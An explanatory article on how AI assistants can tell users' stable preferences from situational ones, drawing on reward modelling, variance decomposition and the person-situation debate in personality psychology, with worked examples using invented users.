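# Situation and stable trait in modelling what users want from AI assistants

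## What an assistant sees, and what it has to infer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a large language model (a neural network that generates text) to answer requests in ordinary language. Many now fit their answers to the person asking. To make this possible, the developer needs some account of what that person wants, and most of the evidence is what people have typed, chosen or done before. This evidence is ambiguous. A user who asks for a short answer may like short answers in general. Or the user may have five minutes before a meeting, when almost anyone would want a short answer. Or the user may want shorter answers than most people do, but only under pressure. The request is the same in all three cases, but the best reply to the user's next question may differ.

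Two invented users, Ana and Ben, have identical tastes. Each wants about 150 words when in a hurry and about 600 when studying. Ana writes to her assistant mostly between meetings, so nine of her ten requests come in a hurry. Ben is preparing for an exam, and nine of his ten come while he is studying in the evening. Anyone who looked only at the lengths they asked for would conclude that Ana likes brief answers and Ben likes thorough ones. That description would fit nine requests out of ten, but it would be wrong about both of them, and it would fail when Ana sits down on a free Sunday to learn some statistics or when Ben has a question on the way to a train.

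### Trait, state and situation

Most of the terms come from personality psychology. A *trait* is a lasting disposition of a person, defined in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) as a pattern "consistent over time and across relevant situations". A *state* is how a person feels, thinks or acts on one occasion. It can have the same content as a trait but is much briefer, as when a sociable person spends one evening withdrawn. The *situation* is the circumstances of a request: the task, the time pressure, the audience and the stakes. Machine-learning papers usually call this "context".

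Ana and Ben have the same tastes, so a trait for brevity cannot explain why their requests differ. A third user, Dora, would have such a trait if she wanted 100 words less than most people both when hurried and when studying. A fourth user, Carl, wants 600 words when hurried, because he won't have time for a follow-up question, and 150 when studying, because he likes to work a subject out by asking questions. Averaged evenly over the two situations, he wants as much text as Ana. He differs from her through a *person-by-situation interaction*, the part of a preference that is specific to this person in this kind of situation and cannot be attributed to either alone. A person's stable way of varying, wanting one thing in situation A and another in situation B, is an *if-then pattern*. Ana, Ben and Carl all have one, but Carl's differs from the other two. How much of the variation in people's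 wishes comes from the situation, the trait and the interaction has to be measured.

A *momentary preference* is what a user wants on this occasion. A *standing preference* is what a user wants across many occasions, even if they don't want it now. On Sunday afternoon, Ana's momentary preference is for a full explanation. She still has a standing preference for brevity when she is in a hurry, but it doesn't apply that afternoon. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) for how assistants use what they remember, starts from the premise that a preference can stay valid while the situation calls for a different response.

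Ana and Ben differ in what Bauditz and colleagues call situation *contact*, the situations a person encounters. The researchers distinguish this from *construal*, how the person interprets those situations, using the example of two commuters in the same traffic jam, one frustrated and feeling trapped, the other calmly listening to music. A calendar entry can show an assistant that Ana has ten minutes before her next meeting, but whether that feels like a rush depends on Ana. A colleague with the same calendar might happily read 600 words.

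Researchers have tried to sort preferences in advance into stable and situational kinds, but they disagree about where tone and style belong. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, groups tone and reasoning style with personality-related traits and describes them as often stable across tasks, while likes, dislikes and topical interests vary more. *EpiPersona* (2026), a method for predicting which response a user will choose, instructs its language model to treat personality, values and social identity as stable, and style, tone and format as dependent on the situation. Ana's short answers could easily be taken as part of her character under the survey's scheme, but they would be situational under *EpiPersona*'s. An assistant couldn't tell from either scheme what she wants on Sunday.

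### Where a picture of the user forms

Some of what an assistant's developer knows concerns users in general. This knowledge is stored in a *reward model*, a model that scores how good a response is. Lambert (2025) describes the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer takes a language model that can already follow requests, collects people's choices between pairs of its responses, trains a reward model on those choices, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In the standard version, the developer pools many people's choices without tracking who made which.

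Other methods keep a separate picture of each person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three families. The simplest puts a description of the user into the prompt, the text that the language model receives before it answers. For Ana, this might be a line about preferring brief replies. Retrieval methods search the user's past records for whatever seems relevant to the new request, but the search may match on shared words and miss what the user needs. If Ana asks about standard deviations on Sunday, the closest record may be Tuesday's question about standard deviations, in which she asked for a two-line answer. The most resource-intensive approach trains on the user's own history, for example by giving each user a personal reward model. It takes a lot of data per person, and with too little the model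 risks overfitting, or learning chance features of a few conversations as if they were the person's taste.

Assistants also keep memories. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can draw on past chats, saved memories, user-written standing instructions, files, and connected applications such as Gmail. The user wrote some of this material to instruct the assistant, but much of the rest is a by-product of other tasks. A memory about Ana is a *stored preference* if it records something about her wishes and the assistant applies it to later conversations. It may or may not correspond to a standing preference. For example, the note "prefers short answers" omits that she was rushing to a meeting at the time.

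Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products to show a person, are older than any of these and work from profiles of past clicks, views and purchases. Assistants can now use such histories too. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a Google feature that lets the Gemini assistant use a person's email, photos, search queries and YouTube history, with permission. The reasoning comes from search, where someone who types "running shoes" usually wants the brands and styles they like rather than a list of bestsellers.

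### Learning from choices between two responses

Developers rely on comparisons because, as Lambert puts it, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. A paid labeller, or sometimes an ordinary user, reads two responses to the same request and picks one. The chosen response need only be better than the other, and both may be right or both wrong.

To turn picks into scores, developers mostly use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and that the chance of a person choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

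P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking A. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is 1 higher than B's and to 88% if it is 2 higher, and falls to 12% if it is 2 lower. Rewards of 5 and 3 give the same 88% as rewards of 1 and −1, so a single reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses.

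The developer knows the choices and has to find the rewards, so training uses the formula in reverse. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a request and response together. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose Ana picked the short response. If the model already scored it 2 points above the long one, the penalty is about 0.13. If the model scored it 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13, and the procedure shifts the scores more towards her choice. This amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, cautions that the formula makes comparisons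 tractable without asserting that human values really are single numbers, and that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure of value.

The reward model's input is the request and the response. If Ana types that she has a meeting in five minutes, the model can learn to use that information. Otherwise, her hurry still affects her choice but isn't in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the name *hidden context* to anything that affects a human's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The chooser's identity is hidden context whenever the developer pools the data. So is the day of the week, if people's preferences change with it and the model isn't given the day. The standard Bradley-Terry model treats the 12% of choices that go against the higher reward as random noise, though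 some of them may reflect Ana's different preferences on Sundays. A developer who left out the hurry and fitted one such model to Ana's choices and another to Ben's would get opposite rewards for brevity, even though Ana and Ben have the same taste.

### Why one choice does not show its own cause

At 8:50 on a Tuesday, Ana chooses the shorter of two responses. She may like brevity everywhere, as Dora does. She may be acting as almost anyone would ten minutes before a meeting, or she may have a taste for brevity under pressure that most people lack. She may also have chosen the response because it was more accurate, regardless of its length. All four explanations predict the same choice here. The assistant would need to see her choices on other occasions to distinguish between them, and it has a record of only this one.

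Users sometimes do things for reasons unrelated to their own tastes. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who bought heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother. An assistant that sees the receipt might conclude that the user enjoys heavy metal. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a user who has hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course. The user goes there out of love for a son, not for golf, but an assistant could easily infer a love of golf. Even hundreds of observations can support the wrong inference when they all come from the same kind of situation.

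Even when Ana explicitly asks an assistant to "keep it short", it has to infer whether she means this answer, any answer when she is busy, or every answer from now on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes between immediate desires (Ana wants a two-line summary), final goals (she wants to get through the meeting) and background desiderata, the unstated standards a reply should meet (she would expect it in the language she wrote in). These distinctions help an assistant work out what Ana wants at 8:50, but not how long she will want it, since even a final goal can expire at ten o'clock.

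More observations help if they are the right kind. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) is a tutorial on statistical models for separating traits from states. It explains that measuring people repeatedly lets a researcher separate what is stable in a person from what belongs to the occasion. If the situations are unknown, the occasion part still mixes a situation's effect on everyone with its particular effect on this person. Separating those effects requires several known situations that are comparable from person to person. For Ana and Ben, that means observing both of them when they are hurried and when they are studying. Ten unlabelled requests from Ana would not be enough, because nine of them come from the same rushed mornings, and a preference caused by constant time pressure looks the same as a stable one.

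*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the key challenge in tracking a user's changing preferences as telling stable signal from transient noise. That distinction works for a whim but fits Ana badly, because her wish for short answers comes and goes in an entirely regular pattern. A system that filtered it out as noise would lose the most useful thing to know about her. The paper also calls for adapting to the task and its urgency, and observes that one user may need different responses when casually exploring a topic than when making a critical decision.

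### What each mistake costs

If an assistant mistakes a momentary preference for a standing one, it will apply that preference where it doesn't belong, and Ana gets two lines about statistics on Sunday. Venkatachary calls a related failure "tunnel vision", as when a coffee lover asks for a trip to Australia and receives an itinerary built around coffee shops. Another user asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks, because there is a marathon coming up. *Over-personalization* is the general term for applying information about a user where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful. A stored preference can also be accurate when the assistant saves it and become outdated later. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of changes to ChatGPT's memory, describes a user who once asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore. After the trip, the assistant still assumes the user is there.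 Some of these errors hurt more than others. Venkatachary's list includes a suggestion of an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left.

The opposite mistake is to treat a standing preference as a momentary one, which forces the user to repeat it. Ana, for example, types "short, please" every working morning. OpenAI's help page gives reducing such repetition as a purpose of memory. Repeating herself takes Ana little effort, but relying on repetition is riskier for some other preferences. A vegetarian who has to restate their diet before every meal plan will sooner or later forget to, and for someone with a food allergy, the same lapse could be dangerous.

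Averaging the two lengths Ana wants does not solve the problem, because a 375-word answer every time would be too long on Tuesday and too short on Sunday.

One of these mistakes is also easier for the user to catch. Ana notices when she has to ask for brevity again, and she can correct the mistake immediately. But when she reads a two-line answer on Sunday about a subject she is just starting to learn, she can't know what the other 550 words would have told her.

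## Dividing a preference into person, situation and their combination

Deciding how much of Ana's Tuesday request to carry over to Sunday calls for numbers. Statisticians split a judgement, meaning any recorded sign of what someone wants on one occasion, into parts that add up:

judgement = overall mean + person + situation + person-by-situation interaction + error

The person part is the difference between someone's average across situations and the overall average. The situation part is the difference between what people on average want in that situation and the overall average. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016), a review of psychological research on person-situation interactions, calculates the interaction as what the person wants in that situation, minus the person's average and the situation's average, plus the overall average. Error is whatever still differs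 between two occasions when the same person is in the same kind of situation.

Suppose that people on average want 250 words when hurried and 550 when studying, so the overall mean is 400. The wishes of the four invented users on a hurried morning then break down like this, leaving out error:

| User | Overall mean | Person | Situation | Interaction | Words wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 400 | −25 | −150 | −75 | 150 |
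| Carl | 400 | −25 | −150 | +375 | 600 |
| Dora | 400 | −100 | −150 | 0 | 150 |

When they are in a hurry, Ana and Dora both want 100 words fewer than the usual 250. Dora's reduction comes entirely from the person part, while Ana's comes mostly from the interaction. When both are studying, the situation part becomes +150 and Ana's interaction becomes +75, so Ana wants 600 words and Dora wants 450.

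### Shares of the variance

To describe a whole population of users, researchers ask how much each part varies. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and if the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total. The variance of the person part is the *between-person variance*. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is its share of the total. Take these invented shares for desired answer length:

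| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person | .20 |
| Situation | .25 |
| Interaction | .25 |
| Error | .30 |

The ICC is .20. That is also the correlation to expect between two judgements by the same person in two situations picked at random.

With these shares, an assistant that knew only each user's exact average could explain at most 20% of the variance in the next judgement. Adding the situation's usual effect on people raises this to 45%, and adding this user's own reaction to the situation raises it to 70%. The remaining 30% cannot be predicted from the user and the kind of situation alone. An assistant that knew only the situation could explain up to 25%, slightly more than one that knew only the user's average.

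### Two theories built on this split

*Generalizability theory* comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends partly on which questions came up and who marked the answers. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, trace it to Cronbach and colleagues, who replaced the single "true score" with a *universe score*, the person's average over all the observations that the decision-maker would accept as equivalent. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from differences in universe scores, so it is a kind of ICC.

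One of their examples shows how large an interaction can be. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the survivor-by-interviewer variance was 1.82. How anxious a survivor seemed, compared with the others, depended almost as much on the pairing with an interviewer as on the survivor. The coefficient was .33 with one interviewer and one rater, and rose to .56 with two of each.

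Test designers treat the interaction between person and question as error because they want a score that would hold for other questions too. In the 1960s the psychologists Endler and Hunt used the same arithmetic but replaced questions with situations and studied the interaction itself, as *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* recounts.

*Latent state-trait theory*, which Steyer and colleagues developed, starts from repeated measurement of the same people. "Latent" means that nobody observes the quantity directly. Geiser, Steyer and colleagues, in *A theory of states and traits*, later restated its definitions in terms of probability, and Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, set them out compactly. The latent state is the value one would expect from this person in this situation. The latent trait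 is the value one would expect from this person, whatever the situation. The difference between them is the *state residual*, and the gap between the latent state and the actual measurement is error:

measurement = trait + state residual + error

The *consistency* of a measure is the share of its variance due to the trait, its *occasion specificity* is the share due to the state residual, and its *reliability* is their sum. The state residual includes the effect of the situation and the interaction between person and situation. If the error in the answer-length example consists only of slip, consistency is .20, occasion specificity is .50 and reliability is .70.

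Ana might want 120 words on one hurried morning and 180 on another because she slept badly before the first, which would be a real difference in her state and not just a slip. Separating such differences from slips takes at least two measurements on the same occasion, for example the length Ana types and the response she picks a minute later. Heo and colleagues simulated data with real situational effects, then analysed them with a model that used a single measurement per occasion. When the effects were large, the model underestimated reliability by about half because it counted real changes of state as error.

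### What a long history can predict

The usual remedy for unreliable single observations is to average many of them. Suppose an assistant averages a user's judgements over *n* occasions, each in a different, randomly drawn situation. The person part keeps its full variance of .20, and the other .80 shrinks to .80/*n*. The reliability of the average, as a measure of the person part, is

.20 / (.20 + .80/*n*)

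For twelve occasions this is .20/.267, or .75. If the assistant computed a second average from twelve other occasions, the two averages would correlate at .75 across users. A developer might well feel confident in a profile that repeats so closely.

But the next request is a single judgement, with the full variance from situation, interaction and error. Its correlation with the twelve-occasion average is only about .39 (.20/√.267), so the average explains about 15% of the variance in that judgement.

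| Occasions averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the next judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 4 | .50 | .32 |
| 12 | .75 | .39 |
| 48 | .92 | .43 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .45 |

The ceiling on the prediction is the square root of .20, about .45. Increasing the number of occasions from 12 to 48 makes the profile much more reliable but hardly improves the prediction.

This ceiling holds for an overall average, but the same records can predict better if the assistant sorts them by situation. The twelve-occasion average, combined with the usual effect of the user's current situation, explains about 40% of the variance. Six earlier judgements from the *same kind* of situation, combined with that effect, explain about 66%, close to the limit of 70%.

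The reliability of .75 also depends on each user having met a different set of situations, so that some users' averages are lower only because they happened to be hurried more often. If everyone had given judgements in the same twelve situations, the situation part would be the same for all users and would not affect comparisons between them. Reliability would then be .20/(.20 + .55/12), or .81.

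Averaging more observations reduces only the effects that vary between them. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this limit when they checked their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models summed up sentences in emojis, and three Bangla speakers rated every model's output for the same 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed from one another. The researchers calculated that with three raters, no number of sentences would give a reliable ranking, because adding sentences doesn't average out the raters' quirks. With 290 sentences, a reliable ranking would take 27 raters. Similarly, observing Ana on another hundred hurried mornings would average out her slips but not the effect of being in a hurry.

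### Many observations of one situation

Now suppose a developer sees each user many times, but always in that user's usual situation, so Ana appears only between meetings and Ben only in the evening. Only error varies within each user's record. The person, situation and interaction parts stay constant for each user and differ between users, so together they look like one stable difference with a share of .20 + .25 + .25 = .70, even though the true person share is still .20.

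Observing each user in only one situation is the design error that matters most for assistants, because more data make the mistaken result more convincing. Averages over twelve such occasions would have an apparent reliability of .97. The problem remains even if users are sometimes observed in another situation. If every user, like Ana and Ben, makes nine requests in ten in one situation and the tenth in another, two randomly chosen requests from the same user come from the same situation 82% of the time, and the apparent person share is still about .61.

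If everyone is put in the same single situation, as a laboratory study might do, the situation part no longer differs between people and drops out of the data, but the person and interaction parts remain merged. Together they make up .45 of the remaining .75, so the person share appears to be .60.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1992, works through the equivalent case for a writing test with three essay topics and two markers. From the same set of marks, the coefficient is .74 if the examiner wants to know how well pupils write on topics in general, and .88 if the examiner cares only about these three topics. It is higher in the second case because a pupil's knack for one of the topics counts as part of the ability being measured instead of as error. Likewise, .70 is the right figure for a developer whose assistant will only ever answer Ana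 between meetings, but it is the wrong one for predicting what she wants on Sunday.

### The data that separate the parts

Each way of collecting judgements allows a different split. With the invented shares, and one judgement per occasion, the results would be:

| What the developer has | What the data can separate |
|---|---|
| Each user many times, in one situation of their own | Person + situation + interaction (.70); error (.30) |
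| All users many times, in one shared situation | Person + interaction (.60); error (.40) |
| Each user in many varied situations, unrecorded | Person (.20); everything else (.80) |
| All users in the same several situations, once each | Person (.20); situation (.25); interaction + error (.55) |
| All users in the same several situations, more than once | All four parts |

In a *crossed* design, researchers observe every person in every situation. Shavelson and Webb point out that observing each combination only once leaves the interaction between person and situation mixed with error. If Carl asks for 600 words on one hurried morning, his request may reflect an unusual reaction to hurry or just an unusual morning. Researchers would need to observe him on another hurried morning to begin to tell which.

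Standard latent state-trait models are not enough here because, as noted earlier, they can be fitted without information about what the situations were. Geiser, Litson and colleagues (2015) add in *Analyzing person, situation and person × situation interaction effects* that these models implicitly assume a trait is the same in every situation. Their extended version requires at least two known situations and at least two occasions within each, and it gives every person a separate stable level for each situation. Tinhof and Mayer apply a model of this family to 425 people who described their negative emotions in everyday life and in life online, on two occasions about eleven days apart. The model takes the difference between each person's two levels. The mean of these differences is the average effect of the situation, and their variance measures how much people differ in their reaction to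 it. For answer length, the difference between studying and hurried is +450 words for Ana, +300 for Dora and −450 for Carl. If it were +300 for everyone, there would be no interaction.

Researchers can create a crossed design by presenting situations to people. Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, used 62 standardized pictures in one online study and 62 first-person videos in another, with more than 600 participants in each. In an assistant's logs, person and situation are correlated, because users choose their own situations and jobs like Ana's come with more rushed mornings. The separate variances then no longer add up to the total. The estimates also need many people and many situations. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of estimated variances the "Achilles heel" of the theory, because in small samples an estimate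 can even fall below zero, which is impossible for a true variance.

### Why the trait share has no single value

Every share in this section is a fraction of the total variance, which depends on which users and situations the researcher sampled. If the developer observes the same users only at work, and this halves the situation and interaction variances, the person share rises from .20 to .27 (.20/.75), although nobody's tastes have changed. If the developer instead keeps the full range of situations and recruits a more mixed group of users, doubling the person variance, the share becomes .33 (.40/1.20). Labelling situations more finely also changes the shares. For example, splitting "hurried" into "before a meeting" and "on a train" turns some of what was error into situation and interaction variance. Brennan warns that it can be "very misleading" to speak of the reliability of a procedure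 without explaining these choices.

Published figures therefore vary widely. *Exploring Occasion Specificity in the Assessment of DSM-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, which analysed a questionnaire that 611 people filled in three times, put the stable share at 79.5% on average. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, put it at about a quarter for psychological profiles inferred from Reddit posts. These results are compatible because a questionnaire of this kind asks people what they are like in general, so respondents have already done much of the averaging over situations, whereas a post records one occasion.

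Some people consistently give higher ratings than others, whatever their tastes. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated AI-written messages encouraging exercise, and differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variance, depending on the question. Some of that may be taste rather than generosity. Sadab and Sakhawat's three raters averaged 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 on the same five-point scale for the same outputs. They also differed in taste. For each additional emoji, one rater's score rose by about a third of a point, another's by less than a tenth, and the remaining rater's not at all. A developer deciding how long answers should be needs to know the differences in taste. Generosity adds the same amount to both responses in a comparison, so it doesn't affect which one a user picks. The person share computed from ratings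 can therefore be much larger than the part that affects users' choices.

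## What the person-situation debate established

For more than two decades, personality psychologists argued over how large these shares are for behaviour, such as how talkative, honest, aggressive or conscientious people are, and over whether knowing someone's traits helps to predict what they will do. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by David Funder, who took part in the argument, traces the debate largely to psychologist Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*.

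### The case against broad traits

Much of the research that Mischel reviewed tested for traits in the same way. If conscientiousness is a trait, the children who are most conscientious in one situation should also be among the most conscientious in others, even if each child's behaviour varies between situations. Researchers measured this with a correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps exactly the same relative position and 0 when behaviour in one situation doesn't help predict behaviour in the other.

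*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a study, published in 1929, in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp to see how extraverted they were. He recorded daily, for example, how much of the time each boy talked at table, or worked and played alone. The average correlation between situations was about .14. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the field for social psychology.

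Other researchers found similar results. Mischel estimated that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded about .30, and that personality test scores predicted particular acts no better. Later critics of traits put the upper limit at .40.

If talkativeness at parties and in seminars correlates at .30, and both follow a bell curve, then whichever of two randomly chosen people talks more at a party will also talk more in a seminar about 60% of the time. At Newcomb's correlation of .14, the figure would be about 54%. Predicting the more talkative person by a coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

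Mischel concluded in 1968 that, with the possible exception of intelligence, "the concept of personality traits as broad dispositions is thus untenable". Most personality psychologists took this as an attack on their whole field, but in his 2004 account Mischel says he meant that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. The 1968 sentence does leave room for narrower dispositions that show only in particular situations, though a reader could easily miss that.

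*Situationism*, the position that grew out of the book, went further. Funder sets out its argument in three steps: personality predicts behaviour only weakly, so situations must be more important, so ordinary people are mistaken when they see stable characters in one another. His objections begin with the first step, as Seymour Epstein's did.

### Averages, and a common scale

Epstein replied in a 1979 paper subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time". He argued that a single act is a poor measure of anyone because it depends so much on the particular occasion. When a researcher averages each person's behaviour over many occasions, the effects of particular occasions tend to cancel out, and the differences between people become stable and predictable.

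Newcomb's discouraging result is itself evidence for this. By the aggregation formula, 21 situations that correlate at an average of .14 give an overall score with a reliability of about .77. The boys did differ in overall extraversion, and another 21 similar situations would have ranked them in much the same order. However, averaging does not change the .14 correlation between single situations, so how talkative a boy was at table still gave little indication of how talkative he would be on a hike.

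Mischel accepted the arithmetic but disputed how psychologists used it. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares the averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather and would understand little about the processes that produce it.

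Another weak point was the step from "traits predict poorly" to "situations must predict well". Trait researchers reported correlations, while experimenters who manipulated situations usually reported differences between groups, so nobody could easily compare the two. Funder and Daniel Ozer put them on the same scale in 1983. They went back to some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. They converted each effect into a correlation:

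| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the incentive | Attitude change | −.36 |
| Hurry | Helping someone in distress | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping someone in distress | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

A minus sign means that more of one variable went with less of the other. For example, people in a greater hurry helped less. In absolute size, the effects are about as large as the upper limit that critics had set for traits. They are also larger than the typical effect of a situation. W. W. Norton cites a later review of social psychology experiments that put that typical effect at .21, with about two-thirds of effects between .06 and .36.

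Funder and Ozer's comparison shows that weak trait effects don't imply powerful situations, but it doesn't establish that person and situation matter equally. An experimenter who varies how hurried people are holds the rest of the situation constant, and a trait questionnaire captures only a little of what is particular to a person. The size of an experimental effect also depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the conditions, so Milgram might have found a smaller effect if he had moved the authority figure a shorter distance.

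Funder also argues that a correlation of .40 was never small. According to a conversion that Rosenthal and Rubin proposed in 1982, it means predicting correctly 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That conversion treats the prediction and the outcome as two-way splits that correlate at .40. If the trait and the behaviour are instead continuous and bell-shaped, and an employer splits each at the midpoint, a correlation of .40 gives 63%. That accuracy may still help the employer decide whether to pay for someone's training.

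People who agree on the figures can still describe them in opposite ways. Funder writes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at the motor vehicle office. William Fleeson writes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. At a correlation of .40 between situations, Fleeson's description is closer to the truth. The best guess for someone who talks more than 98% of people at the party is that they would talk more than about 79% of them in the second situation, so they would be talkative there but seldom the most talkative. Funder may be right about some behaviours, such as how loudly people speak and how much they gesture, which he notes probably vary less between situations than what people do to reach a goal, such as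 impressing someone.

Another reply was that averaging over all situations hides the difference between strong and weak ones. In a *strong* situation, such as a red traffic light, nearly everyone knows what to do and does it. In a *weak* one, such as a free afternoon, people have to decide for themselves, so their personalities should show in what they do. Mischel himself helped develop this idea in the 1970s.

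Part of the strong situation hypothesis is bound to be true, because where everyone acts alike there are no differences for a trait to predict. It is harder to establish that traits generally predict behaviour better as situations get weaker. *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009) reviewed the research and found surprisingly little good evidence for this. In the same year, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio pooled studies of job performance and found some support, as conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations that gave workers more freedom. The hypothesis is easy to confirm by accident, since a researcher may call a situation strong precisely because people behave alike in it.

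*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, a study that tracked people through their ordinary days, discusses a more recent model that distinguishes strong and weak persons as well as strong and weak situations. In this model, personality affects behaviour most when a situation invites that behaviour to a moderate degree. For example, almost nobody is chatty during an exam and almost everybody is at a reunion, but whether someone chats with strangers on a train depends more on their personality.

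### Variable moments, stable averages

Most of the early evidence came from a handful of situations that researchers had chosen. In *experience sampling*, people instead report what they are doing as they go about their lives. In a typical study by Fleeson, participants carried a handheld computer for a few weeks. Several times a day they rated their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. The ratings for each trait formed a distribution showing how often each person had acted at each level.

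Fleeson (2001) found that the distributions were wide. The typical person varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages differed from one another. Behaviour varied as much as emotions, which most people think of as passing states. *How Stable, Really?* summarizes a later set of studies by Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), which found that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". This means that most introverts spend part of an ordinary fortnight acting like extraverts.

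Fleeson averaged each person's ratings for one week and found that these averages correlated at around .9 with the averages for another week. With a correlation that high, the more extraverted of two randomly chosen people, on average, in one week would also be the more extraverted the next week about 86% of the time.

Averaging reconciles the two results, as it did for Newcomb's boys. Even if differences between people accounted for only a quarter of the variance in momentary behaviour, people's averages over 35 independent reports in one week would correlate at about .92 with their averages over 35 in another. So the .9 correlation shows that each person's behaviour varies around a stable average, not that behaviour is more consistent than Mischel had thought. Fleeson also found that some people are reliably more changeable than others, so the amount of variation is itself partly a characteristic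 of the person.

Sceptics could explain away both results. A person's weekly averages might be stable only because the weeks are alike. A librarian who spends Monday to Friday in a quiet building might be as loud as anyone if she worked in a bar. The variability came from self-reports, so people may have felt bold at noon and timid at three while looking much the same to everyone around them.

Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, designed a study to address both objections. They brought 97 people into the laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each and had 183 observers rate their behaviour. The researchers controlled the setting, so participants' consistency could not come from situations they had chosen for themselves. Using observers also meant that the ratings did not depend on how participants saw themselves.

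Under these conditions, the features of each person's distribution were still highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. The researchers concluded that the consistency came from the people rather than their situations. The observers' ratings, like the earlier self-reports, showed more variation within people than between them. People really did change from one hour to the next, in ways that others could see and that affected them.

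This study is the strongest evidence that stable averages are not merely the product of stable surroundings, and researchers still rarely control the situations in such work. But laboratory sessions cover only a small part of what people meet in a year, and someone's average over these sessions need not match their average at work or at home. The study also removed a source of consistency that exists outside the laboratory, where people choose many of their situations. The librarian chose the library, perhaps because she is quiet, and working there makes her behaviour steadier still.

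A laboratory can draw out a wider range of behaviour than one might expect. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a project in which participants took part in 22 activities over several occasions, including playing bingo and Twister, telling embarrassing stories and discussing dilemmas in medical ethics. After each activity, participants rated their own behaviour and two observers rated it using the same words, so that the researchers could check whether outsiders noticed the changes from one activity to the next.

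Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) built these findings into *whole trait theory*, which splits a trait into two joined parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, so calling someone extraverted describes where their states centre and how widely they spread. The explanatory part consists of the mental processes proposed to produce those states, such as how people interpret a situation and what they want from it. A highly extraverted person may be quiet in a seminar because she has come to listen, and loud at dinner because she wants company. The theory leaves researchers to identify which processes produce which states.

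### If-then patterns at a summer camp

An average and a spread still don't show *when* a person acts in a given way. Mischel (2004) imagines two men with the same average level of aggression. One is harsh with people he has power over and exceptionally friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who worked for them would notice the difference at once.

Shoda, Mischel and Wright tested whether such patterns are real by studying children at a summer camp, as Newcomb had done more than half a century earlier. Their results, published in 1994, are the main evidence in Mischel and Shoda. The camp was a six-week residential programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression, and observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

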